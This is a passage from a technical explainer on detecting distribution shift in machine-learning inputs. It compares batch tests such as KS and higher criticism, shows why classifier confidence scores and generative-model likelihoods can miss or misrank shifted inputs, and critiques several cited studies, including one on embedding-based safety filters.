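| 0.04 | 0.016 | no batch is large enough |

The figure of 19 is rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation. At these batch sizes, the test would detect the shift only about half the time, because the observed distance can fall above or below the true one. She would need more inputs to detect the shift reliably, although a shift that moves several of the ten outputs gives the test several chances to detect it.

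Going from δ = 1.0 to δ = 0.1 multiplies the batch size by about 120 instead of 100, and below 0.05 the rule no longer holds even approximately. This happens because the reference sample contributes a term of 1/10,000 that remains however large the batch becomes, so the critical value never falls below 1.73/100, or about 0.017. With D = 0.4, the test is unlikely to detect any share below about 0.043 unless the engineer collects more reference inputs.

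### Many weak shifts and a few strong ones

A batch test can detect shifts that a per-input detector can't usefully flag. Suppose a thin haze covers every picture, so δ = 1, and a per-input detector's AUROC is only 0.6. If the scores of clear and hazy pictures follow normal distributions with equal variance, their means are 0.36 standard deviations apart and the KS distance between them is about 0.14. With the same significance level and reference sample as before, a batch of about 150 pictures gives a 50% chance of an alarm. But if the per-input detector accepts 95% of clear pictures, it flags only about 10% of hazy ones.

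*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) simulates this trade-off with 1,000 inputs divided into batches of ten, where half of the inputs in every tenth batch are shifted. Combining the ten per-input results in each batch detected nearly all the shifted batches but couldn't identify the shifted inputs within them. Some shifts don't show up in single inputs. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) mentions outliers that look ordinary one at a time but vary less as a group than clean inputs do.

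Suppose instead that one picture in a thousand is extreme, perhaps because a leaf has covered the lens, and that these pictures score higher than any clear one. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten of them. A per-input detector with its threshold at the highest of the 10,000 reference scores flags all of them, along with about one clear picture. The threshold has to be this strict because a threshold that accepts 95% of clear pictures would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

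The KS test can't detect these ten pictures. The gap F_r(z) − F_p(z) is never more than 1, so the distance between the batch and the clean distribution is at most 0.001, far below the floor of 0.017. The engineer would need about six million inputs in the batch and as many in the reference sample to bring the critical value down to 0.001.

Other batch tests can detect them, however. The tail-run test, which Huang also studied, sorts the two samples together and counts how many scores from the new batch rank above the highest reference score. If both samples are clean and equally large, a run of ten has a probability of about (1/2)¹⁰, or one in a thousand, so ten covered lenses would set off an alarm at the 0.005 level.

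### Higher criticism

The KS test is weak against rare shifts because it compares the raw size of the gaps. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) explains that the gap at z has chance variance F(z)(1 − F(z))/n. This variance is largest at the median, so the middle of the distribution dominates the test. A gap in the tail may be much larger than chance would produce there and still be too small to affect the result.

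Higher criticism is a batch test that divides each gap by its own standard deviation. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell his story of a young psychologist who runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. But chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed to measure the whole collection of tests by

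√n × (fraction significant at 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

and to take a value of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect. The psychologist's value is −0.43.

Donoho and Jin extended this from one level to many. They calculate the statistic at every level α up to some limit, often ½, and take the maximum:

HC = max over α of √n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

To apply this to a shift detector, an engineer gives each input a p-value, the probability that a clean input would score at least as high. The result is still one decision about the whole batch.

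Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then replaced 1,000 of them with scores from a normal distribution with mean 2.04, so δ is 0.001. The table shows the expected number of these scores above various thresholds.

| Threshold | Expected above it if all are clean | Extra because of the shift | Standard deviation of the clean count | Extra, in standard deviations |
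|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 479 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 158,655 | 692 | 365 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 493 | 149 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 167 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The KS test depends on the third column. Even if the clean distribution is known exactly, an alarm at the 0.05 level requires an excess of about 1,360 scores at some threshold, and the largest expected excess is about 690. Higher criticism depends on the last column, where the excess reaches more than four standard deviations. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), reports 100 simulations with nearly the same settings, in which the higher criticism values for mixed samples were well separated from those for clean ones.

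Shifted scores are most common near 2.04, but the strongest evidence is further out, because clean scores become rarer faster than shifted ones. Donoho and Jin show that for weak shifts in very large samples, the best place to look is at twice the size of the shift.

A per-input detector would do badly on the same data. With a threshold of 4, it would flag about 57 scores, of which 25 would be shifted, and miss the other 975 shifted scores. The shifted inputs are too rare for the KS test to detect and their shift is too small to identify them one by one, but higher criticism can usually detect their presence.

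A single clean score with a tiny p-value can make the statistic very large by chance. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant, HC⁺, which leaves out p-values of 1/n or less. In their simulations with 125,000 clean scores, the critical value at the 5% level was 4.75 for the original statistic and 3.30 for HC⁺.

### How rare and how weak a shift can be

In the 1990s the statistician Yuri Ingster worked out when such a mixture is detectable at all. The theory describes the share of shifted scores as δ = n^(−β) and the size of the shift as μ = √(2r ln n), so a larger β means a rarer shift and a larger r a stronger one. When β is between ½ and 1, the detection boundary is

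ρ*(β) = β − ½ for β up to ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β

If r is above ρ*(β), the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test, makes almost no errors in large enough samples. If r is below ρ*(β), no test does better than guessing. The likelihood ratio test requires δ and μ in advance, but Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism has the same boundary without requiring either.

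For example, ten shifted scores in 10,000 correspond to β = ¾. The boundary is then r = ¼, a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. The highest of 10,000 clean scores is usually nearly 4 standard deviations above the mean, so most shifted scores at the boundary would fall within the range of the clean ones.

When β is ¾ or more, an alarm based only on the highest score in the batch has the same boundary as higher criticism. In theory, a strict per-input threshold is therefore as good a batch alarm as any when shifted inputs are that rare. For β between ½ and ¾, higher criticism can detect weaker shifts than the highest-score alarm can. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values by adding their logarithms, fails for every β above ½ unless the shift is stronger than this theory covers.

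When β is below ½, δ is larger than 1/√n, and there are enough shifted inputs to affect the middle of the distribution. Huang varied δ in simulations with two samples of 100,000 inputs each. At δ = 0.1, the KS test and higher criticism both did about as well as the likelihood ratio test. At δ = 0.001, the KS test had no power, while higher criticism was only slightly worse than the likelihood ratio test. At δ = 0.0001, or about ten shifted inputs, higher criticism did much worse than the likelihood ratio test, and the tail-run test did better than higher criticism.

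This suggests that higher criticism would not have fixed the softmax test's failure at δ = 0.1 in *Failing Loudly*, at least with 10,000 images and for shifts like those in this theory. At that batch size, 1/√n is 0.01, so a share of 0.1 does not count as rare in the theory. The smallest share that Rabanser and colleagues tried was too large to show the main advantage of tail-based tests.

The theory also describes the limit of ever-larger batches, which real batches may be far from reaching. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected evidence for a weak shift (r = 0.05) with δ = 1/√n, which is detectable in theory. It was 1.64 with a million scores and 2.29 with ten billion, below the approximate values that higher criticism reaches on clean data of those sizes (2.29 and 2.50, respectively).

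### When the clean distribution is only a sample

So far, the p-values have come from a known clean distribution. In practice an engineer has only a reference sample, and can estimate an input's p-value as

(1 + number of reference scores at least as abnormal) / (number of reference scores + 1)

With 10,000 reference scores, no p-value can be smaller than 1/10,001, however strange the input is. This limit matters most for tests that rely on a few very small p-values, such as Simes' method and the harmonic mean. In the simulation with batches of ten, where Bates and colleagues had 1,000 reference scores, both of these tests detected nothing. Fisher's method did well because each shifted batch contained several shifted inputs.

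The p-values also depend on one another because they all come from the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the reference sample, Fisher's method at a nominal level of 5% raises false alarms on about 20.5% of clean batches. They give corrections that restore the intended rate.

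Huang's version of higher criticism uses only the ranks of the scores in the combined sample, so it doesn't need a known distribution. With two samples of comparable size, it still reaches the detection boundary. Magnani and colleagues also want to estimate how many outliers a batch contains, but they note that existing bounds based on higher criticism require independent p-values. Their own method chooses among several other tests, since Simes' method suits rare, strong signals and Fisher's suits many weak ones. Trying every test on a batch and keeping the strongest result would cause extra false alarms, so they set aside some clean data for choosing the test and hide which of the remaining inputs belong to the batch. On particle-collision data with 10,000 events in each test set, the method gave much more informative results than a standard procedure for identifying outliers one by one.

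### Contamination in data streams

In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) compared batch tests on seven public datasets with small shares of shifted inputs. The datasets are tables of measurements with 3 to 64 columns, including network traffic and spacecraft sensor readings, and no classifier is involved. For each dataset and each of five random seeds, Asadi drew 40 clean batches and 40 contaminated ones, generally of 500 inputs each. The shifted inputs were those labeled as anomalies in the dataset. The AUROC figures here are for whole batches.

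Asadi's statistic uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the clean data as a set of overlapping clusters. An input is unexplained if it lies too far from every cluster, and a batch's score is its fraction of unexplained inputs. A common rule counts anything more than three standard deviations away as too far. This rule fails with many columns, because a typical clean input with d columns is about √d standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. On the datasets with 36 and 64 columns, the rule gave an AUROC of 0.50 at δ = 0.1. Asadi replaced it with a radius that grows with d and should contain 99% of a cluster's inputs, which raised the AUROC to 1.00 and 0.89 respectively.

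When 20% of the inputs were shifted (δ = 0.2), most of the eight existing tests in the comparison were nearly perfect. At δ = 0.05, the new statistic averaged 0.94 across the datasets, and the best existing test averaged 0.87. At δ = 0.02, or ten shifted inputs in 500, the new statistic averaged 0.86 and the best existing test averaged 0.73. MMD and a domain classifier both fell to 0.60, and a method based on KS distances fell to 0.57.

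The dilution formula accounts for the last of these. Ten shifted inputs in a batch of 500 can produce a KS distance of at most 0.02, well below the critical value of about 0.086 for two samples of 500 at the 0.05 level. The new statistic works much like Tukey's formula at a level of 0.01. If the model fits well, about five of 500 clean inputs are unexplained, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so ten more unexplained inputs stand out clearly.

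The comparison was somewhat uneven because Asadi fitted the mixture model to the full training set, while most of the other tests had a reference sample of only 500 inputs. But two of the others also used the full training set and still averaged only 0.55 to 0.58 at δ = 0.02. Asadi also tried a simpler statistic from the same model, the average negative log-likelihood of the inputs in the batch. It matched the new statistic's 0.86 at δ = 0.02, so the advantage at small shares seems to come from scoring each input against a model of clean data rather than from the new statistic's way of counting. The average was less robust, however, and scored 0.55 on the 64-column dataset at δ = 0.1.

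Both statistics do badly when the inputs are all ordinary and only their proportions change, as on the market day with twice as many vans. Asadi created shifts of this kind by drawing more clean inputs from the largest clusters. On the three datasets where this left almost no inputs outside the clusters, the fraction of unexplained inputs had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01. MMD, which had done little better than guessing when ten of 500 inputs were anomalies, scored at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

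## Why do confidence scores miss shifted inputs?

A per-input detector can find a few shifted inputs in a large batch only if its score is abnormal for them. Confidence scores are popular because every classifier already produces them, but they often fall in the normal range for inputs that look nothing like the training data.

### Three scores on the same pictures

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image x into a list of features e(x), the numbers in the layer just before the output. The output layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit f_k(x), and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

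p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

MSP and energy are both confidence scores and come from the logits. The Mahalanobis distance is a feature-distance score.

MSP(x) = max_k p(k | x)

energy(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

In the last formula, μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and the covariance matrix S describes how the features vary within a class. M is therefore the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features vary within a class. A detector flags inputs with a low MSP, a high energy or a large M.

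Suppose the car park's classifier has only three classes and two features. Feature a measures how tall and boxy the body is, and feature b measures how large the wheels are. Cars average (0, 0), vans (3, 0) and lorries (3, 3), and each feature varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the ideal logits are 0 for car, 3a − 4.5 for van and 3a + 3b − 9 for lorry.

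| Picture | Features (a, b) | Logits (car, van, lorry) | MSP | Energy | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical van, clean | (3, 0) | 0, 4.5, 0 | 0.98 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Very large van, clean | (3, 1.5) | 0, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.50 | −5.2 | 2.25 |
| Foggy van | (1.5, 0) | 0, 0, −4.5 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 2.25 |
| Tractor | (2, 6) | 0, 1.5, 15 | 0.999998 | −15.0 | 10 |
| Motorhome | (3, 0) | 0, 4.5, 0 | 0.98 | −4.5 | 0 |

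The very large van is a clean input that could be mistaken for a lorry. It has the same MSP as the foggy van, which could be mistaken for a car, so any threshold that flags one flags the other. Energy separates the two vans, but both energy and MSP rank the tractor as the most normal picture in the table. With two features, about 95% of clean pictures have a Mahalanobis distance below 6, so a detector with that threshold flags the tractor but accepts the foggy van. The motorhome has the same features as a typical van, so no score computed from the features or logits can flag it without also flagging typical vans.

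Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not determine. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The example fixes the level by setting the car logit to zero, but in a real network the level depends partly on incidental details of training.

### What a classifier learns

The tractor's MSP of 0.999998 is calculated correctly. The softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the three classes, so they are conditional on the picture showing a car, a van or a lorry. If it did show one of these, such large wheels would make "lorry" almost certain. A tractor is none of them, but the formula has no term for objects outside the three classes.

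Li and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with detectors built on classifiers. Training rewards a network only for features that separate its own classes, even if those features don't set the classes apart from everything else. A cat–dog classifier can therefore confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has some of the features that distinguish the two.

One small network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another small network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

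The best batch test in *Failing Loudly* used the same softmax outputs, but it can detect shifts that confidence scores miss. A KS test responds to any change in the distribution of the outputs, including an excess of inputs classified as lorries with high confidence. A per-input detector with an MSP threshold responds only to low confidence.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that on inputs extremely far from the training data, the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common type of network, rises rather than falling as one might expect. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, t) for an input t. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

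If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each has flat sides. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. If one class's logit grows faster than the others, its lead increases without limit and its probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting point x, as long as no two classes have the same slopes within a region. In the three-class example, the tractor's lorry logit leads its van logit by 13.5. Multiplying the tractor's features by ten, to (20, 60), increases that lead to 175.5.

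Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data. This result depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, every unit's output shrinks towards zero with distance from the training points, so all K classes get a probability close to 1/K for inputs far away.

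The theorem proves that a ReLU network's design doesn't force confidence down on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded, so α can't grow forever. Experiments are needed to measure how often networks give real photographs undeserved confidence.

### Confidence as corruption gets worse

Unlike with tractors, the classifier can still be right under a covariate shift such as fog. The hope is that its confidence falls as much as its accuracy does. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

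Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this with 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured calibration and did not run a detector with a threshold. Each corrupted test set contained only corrupted images, so δ was 1. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen to calibrate the classifier on clean data, worked well for weak corruption. Under strong corruption, the scaled classifier's calibration error grew considerably, so good calibration on clean inputs did not guarantee good calibration on shifted ones.

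The best method under strong corruption was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Ovadia and colleagues used ten, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave digit classifiers images from a dataset that contains no digits, and most methods produced highly confident predictions. These networks are small by current standards, but experiments have found the same kinds of error in much larger ones.

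### How often the scores fail

Li and colleagues measured confidence scores on 14 ImageNet classifiers, from the small ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on images from across the internet. The shifted inputs came from three datasets: ImageNet-OOD, which contains new object classes, iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals, and Textures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of the shifted ones on average. Energy and two similar scores each accepted more than 60% on average. Textures were easier to detect than new objects, with MSP accepting an average of about 60% of Textures images and about 73% of ImageNet-OOD images. Even with DINOv2, MSP accepted between 45% and 56% of shifted images.

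Confidence scores fail on clean images that get low confidence and on shifted images that get high confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Like the very large van, these are clean inputs, but the classifier reasonably gives them low confidence because more than one label could fit. Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD images and found AUROCs of only around 0.6. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because a well-calibrated classifier should also give ambiguous images low confidence. Among shifted inputs, photographs of striped textures received such high confidence that the scores barely separated them from clean images.

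The language results look even worse. The tested version of BART, a language model, was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, including fiction and conversation, while the shifted sentences came from image captions, in a dataset called SNLI. FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four scores, and random scores would give 95%. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift and the model may well have labelled many of the pairs correctly. FPR95 counts missed shifts, and an unknown share of them are silent failures. For a second dataset, QNLI, the text of the paper gives an FPR95 above 92%, but its table gives 82.6% to 88.4%.

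### Could a better score use the same features?

A detection rate might be low because the score is poor or because the features lack the necessary information. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled examples of both clean and shifted features, which no real detector has. They reason that if even the oracle cannot separate the two groups, no feature-based method can, so they call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 0.05 for the large DINOv2 network.

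The oracle is a good guide but not a strict bound, because it is limited to a flat boundary. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, produces curved ones. A more flexible oracle might separate more of the inputs.

The larger part of the error often came from irrelevant features. Networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but only a few distinguish any particular kind of shifted input, and the rest add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. When Li and colleagues used the shifted images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the distance's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of shifted input will arrive.

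Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently measured a similar gap with a different signal, the changes in a network's internal representation when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear reader trained with labels separated clean from shifted inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. None of the per-input detectors fitted on clean data alone closed the gap. Balachandran attributes this to the Mahalanobis formula, which gives little weight to directions in which clean inputs vary a lot, even though the evidence of a shift can lie in those directions.

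### Is there an easy fix?

Li and colleagues conclude that there is no simple fix, and they examine several proposals. The most direct is outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = (error on labelled clean inputs) + λ × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

The outliers are images from outside the classifier's classes, and λ sets their weight. Training the network to have low confidence on them is meant to lower its confidence on other unfamiliar inputs too.

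In Li and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of most new-class shifts, though not of MNIST digits, which look quite unlike the outliers used in training. *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 19.8% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with new classes similar to the familiar ones, and 17.4% after adjusting the outliers' target probabilities. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with more distant shifts, the figures were 35.2% and 33.1%. Results were weaker in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), where the classifier had 100 ImageNet classes. FPR95 was 69.2%, even though the outliers came from 800 other classes. A newer variant lowered it to 63.6%, but AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.808.

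In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images of familiar classes by over 10%. In the car park, a classifier trained to give low confidence to any unusual image might detect more tractors but misclassify more vans in fog.

Adding a "something else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network classified bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

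The case against ensembles is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which disappears with more clean data even though shifted inputs remain just as possible. In their example, a Bayesian version of a single output layer did get worse at detection as the data increased. But a single layer on fixed features can represent far fewer functions than a whole network. Several large networks can make the same predictions on every clean input and still make different predictions on a shifted one, such as a tractor. Ovadia and colleagues also found a real advantage for ensembles, although it was in calibration on corrupted images of familiar classes rather than in detecting new classes.

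Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't always make shifted inputs easier to detect either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 per-input detectors on each of 56 trained or collected versions of the same ResNet-50 network. Average AUROC rose with clean accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some of the training techniques that raise accuracy further also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so clean and shifted inputs overlap more.

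Larger models with broader pre-training have done much better on some tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on the network EVA02-L. The best detector for each dataset had an FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best detectors were chosen using the test results. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues had already noticed a jump in AUROC for models trained on this collection.

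Rozumnyi and colleagues then used 655 images that ImageNet's creators had put in one of its 1,000 classes by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. EVA02-L with its best detector accepted 65.0% of these images, and DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4%. The images are unusually hard, since people had already mislabelled them, but the results suggest that network size alone doesn't solve the problem.

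The same study also tested models that compare an image with written class names, and this experiment bears most directly on the claim that there is no easy fix. Such a model can take extra names for things that are not among its classes. Its score is the share of the image's total similarity that goes to the familiar names:

score = (similarity to familiar names) / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to extra names)

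Adding names for unfamiliar objects gives the softmax formula the alternatives it lacks, so an image of a tractor can match "tractor" better than "lorry". Averaged over eight models, FPR95 was 77.8% with the best score that used only the familiar names. It fell to 58.6% with the names of about 20 similar but different things for each class, suggested by a GPT model, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the objects in the shifted images.

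The last figure doesn't describe a usable detector, because nobody knows the correct names in advance. It does show that these models' features contained most of the necessary information, even for very hard images. Li and colleagues are therefore right that a classifier's confidence measures the wrong thing, but their "irreducible" errors depend on what the network has learned, and some information about the alternatives can remove many of them. It therefore helps if an engineer can list the unfamiliar things likely to appear at a car park gate.

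That advice works less well when the possible new inputs are too similar to the familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, and used a second network to guide their training. For a ResNet-50, this reduced the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% on images of a different kind. The guiding network on its own reached 1.1%, but it accepted 81.2% of images from new classes of the same kind as the familiar ones. The paper calls detecting these classes "largely unsolved".

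In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a per-input detector can't, in general, learn from clean inputs alone, even if no input could be both clean and shifted. But it can learn if every shifted input is at least some known distance τ from every possible clean one. The detector then accepts any input closer than τ to a clean training example and flags the rest. It never accepts a shifted input, and it flags fewer clean ones as training examples accumulate. For images, the number of examples needed could be enormous, and the motorhome in the three-class example breaks the distance assumption if the detector receives only the features. The proof does not contradict Li and colleagues, since this detector uses no classifier.

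### Average confidence as an alarm

An operator can also use confidence as a simple batch test by averaging it over many predictions and watching for a drop. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, examined a case where this might matter. Some safety filters are small classifiers that take as input a language model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers representing the text. When a company updates the language model, the embeddings change, but the filter may stay the same.

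The researchers trained a filter to separate toxic from harmless comments, using embeddings from two Qwen models. They simulated an update by adding random noise to the test embeddings and rescaling each to length 1. The filter's AUROC for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 0.85 to about 0.50. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. A per-input detector that flagged confidence below 0.8 would have missed all of those errors.

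The filter's confidence depends on how far its logit is from zero in either direction. Noise can change the sign of logits without bringing them closer to zero on average, so the labels become wrong while the confidence stays high.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence won't reliably detect such a breakdown, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of 100 predictions has a standard error of 0.015. A fall of 0.12 is eight times that, so a monitor that compared the batch with clean reference data would easily detect it. Judging the harm is harder, because a mean confidence of 0.73 doesn't suggest that the filter's accuracy has dropped to 51.7%, which is close to chance for two equally common classes.

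Detection becomes harder if only some of the inputs drift. In the experiment all of them did, so δ was 1. If a company sent a tenth of its traffic to the updated model first, mean confidence would be

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.838

a fall of only 0.012. With the same standard deviation, this is two standard errors for a batch of 625 and less than one for a batch of 100. The tenth of the traffic that had drifted would meanwhile get nearly random labels.

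The paper's most striking claim is that this collapse requires a drift of only about one degree. Its formulas don't support that. The main experiment adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions, and the appendix gives the same formula without scaling the noise down. The total length of the noise is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

compared with an embedding of length 1. Since random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the embedding, the angle is arctan(0.6), or about 31 degrees. The appendix's own signal-to-noise calculation also multiplies 0.02² by 896, which is the square of this length.

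One of the paper's other kinds of drift, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding, does come to about one degree. Apart from a tiny effect of the rescaling, this moves all the logits of a linear filter by the same amount, so the ranking of the comments and the AUROC should hardly change. But the paper reports that every kind of drift brought the AUROC close to 0.50 at the largest magnitude, which suggests that its code and its formulas differ.

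Sahoo and colleagues also report that the filter made more confident errors with an instruction-tuned model than with a base model, and they attribute this to instruction tuning. But the two models also differed in size (4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters), which could equally be the cause. The experiment is evidence that confidence can stay high while a classifier fails under a large disturbance. It doesn't show whether an ordinary model update would cause such a disturbance, and they list the amount of drift in real updates as unknown.

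## Why can a likelihood model rate shifted inputs as more normal than clean ones?

A generative model learns the distribution of its inputs without labels, so its likelihood score, log p(x), doesn't rely on the assumption behind a classifier's confidence that the input belongs to one of the classifier's classes. A per-input detector can flag inputs with low scores as unlike the training data. On images, however, this score can rank inputs backwards, with shifted inputs scoring higher than clean ones.

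### House numbers and horses

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and used it to score SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns each image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training makes these numbers follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal one. The likelihood is

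log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Clean test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

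Each image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means the average SVHN image scores about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 image. Nearly the whole distribution of SVHN scores is higher, so a few odd images don't explain the gap.

Two other kinds of model behaved the same way: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a short random code. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. But a Glow model trained on SVHN instead does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

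### How a perfect model can rank inputs backwards

Suppose the model has learned the clean distribution p exactly, and let q be the distribution of the test inputs. Since log p = log q − log(q/p), averaging over q gives

E_q[log p] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

Here KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p), measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. H(q) is the entropy of the test inputs, or how unpredictable they are. For clean inputs, the mismatch is zero and the average score is −H(p). Shifted inputs therefore score higher on average whenever their entropy is lower than that of clean inputs by more than the mismatch.

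Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, proposed this to explain the SVHN result, since house numbers look simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. They did not measure the two terms on real images because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

A Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. Let the clean inputs have 3,072 independent values, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect model's score is then

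log p(x) = −(3,072/2) ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

which depends only on the length of x. These are the scores, in nats (units of natural logarithm), for inputs with three different variances:

| Variance of the inputs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (shifted) | −3,207 | 10 |
| 1 (clean) | −4,359 | 39 |
| 1.75 (shifted) | −5,511 | 69 |

The inputs with variance 0.25 score 1,152 nats higher than clean ones on average, or about 29 standard deviations of the clean scores. Their mismatch with the model lowers their average score by 977 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 2,129. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to turn such averages into a statement about single inputs, and here it shows that a shifted input scores higher than a clean one at least 99.8% of the time. A detector that flags low scores would therefore have an AUROC of almost 0. Flagging high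 scores instead would fix this case but fail on the inputs with variance 1.75.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They built a version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, and SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10. They used a rough approximation to show that the gap should depend on pixel variance. SVHN has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Lowering an image's contrast also raised its likelihood, as the approximation predicts.

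The inversion seems to be less of a problem in tables of measurements. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why it is rare there. The Gaussian example suggests one possible reason. The gap in mean score grows in proportion to the number of values, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. For a table with ten columns, the gap would be 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 29 for 3,072 values.

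### Competing explanations

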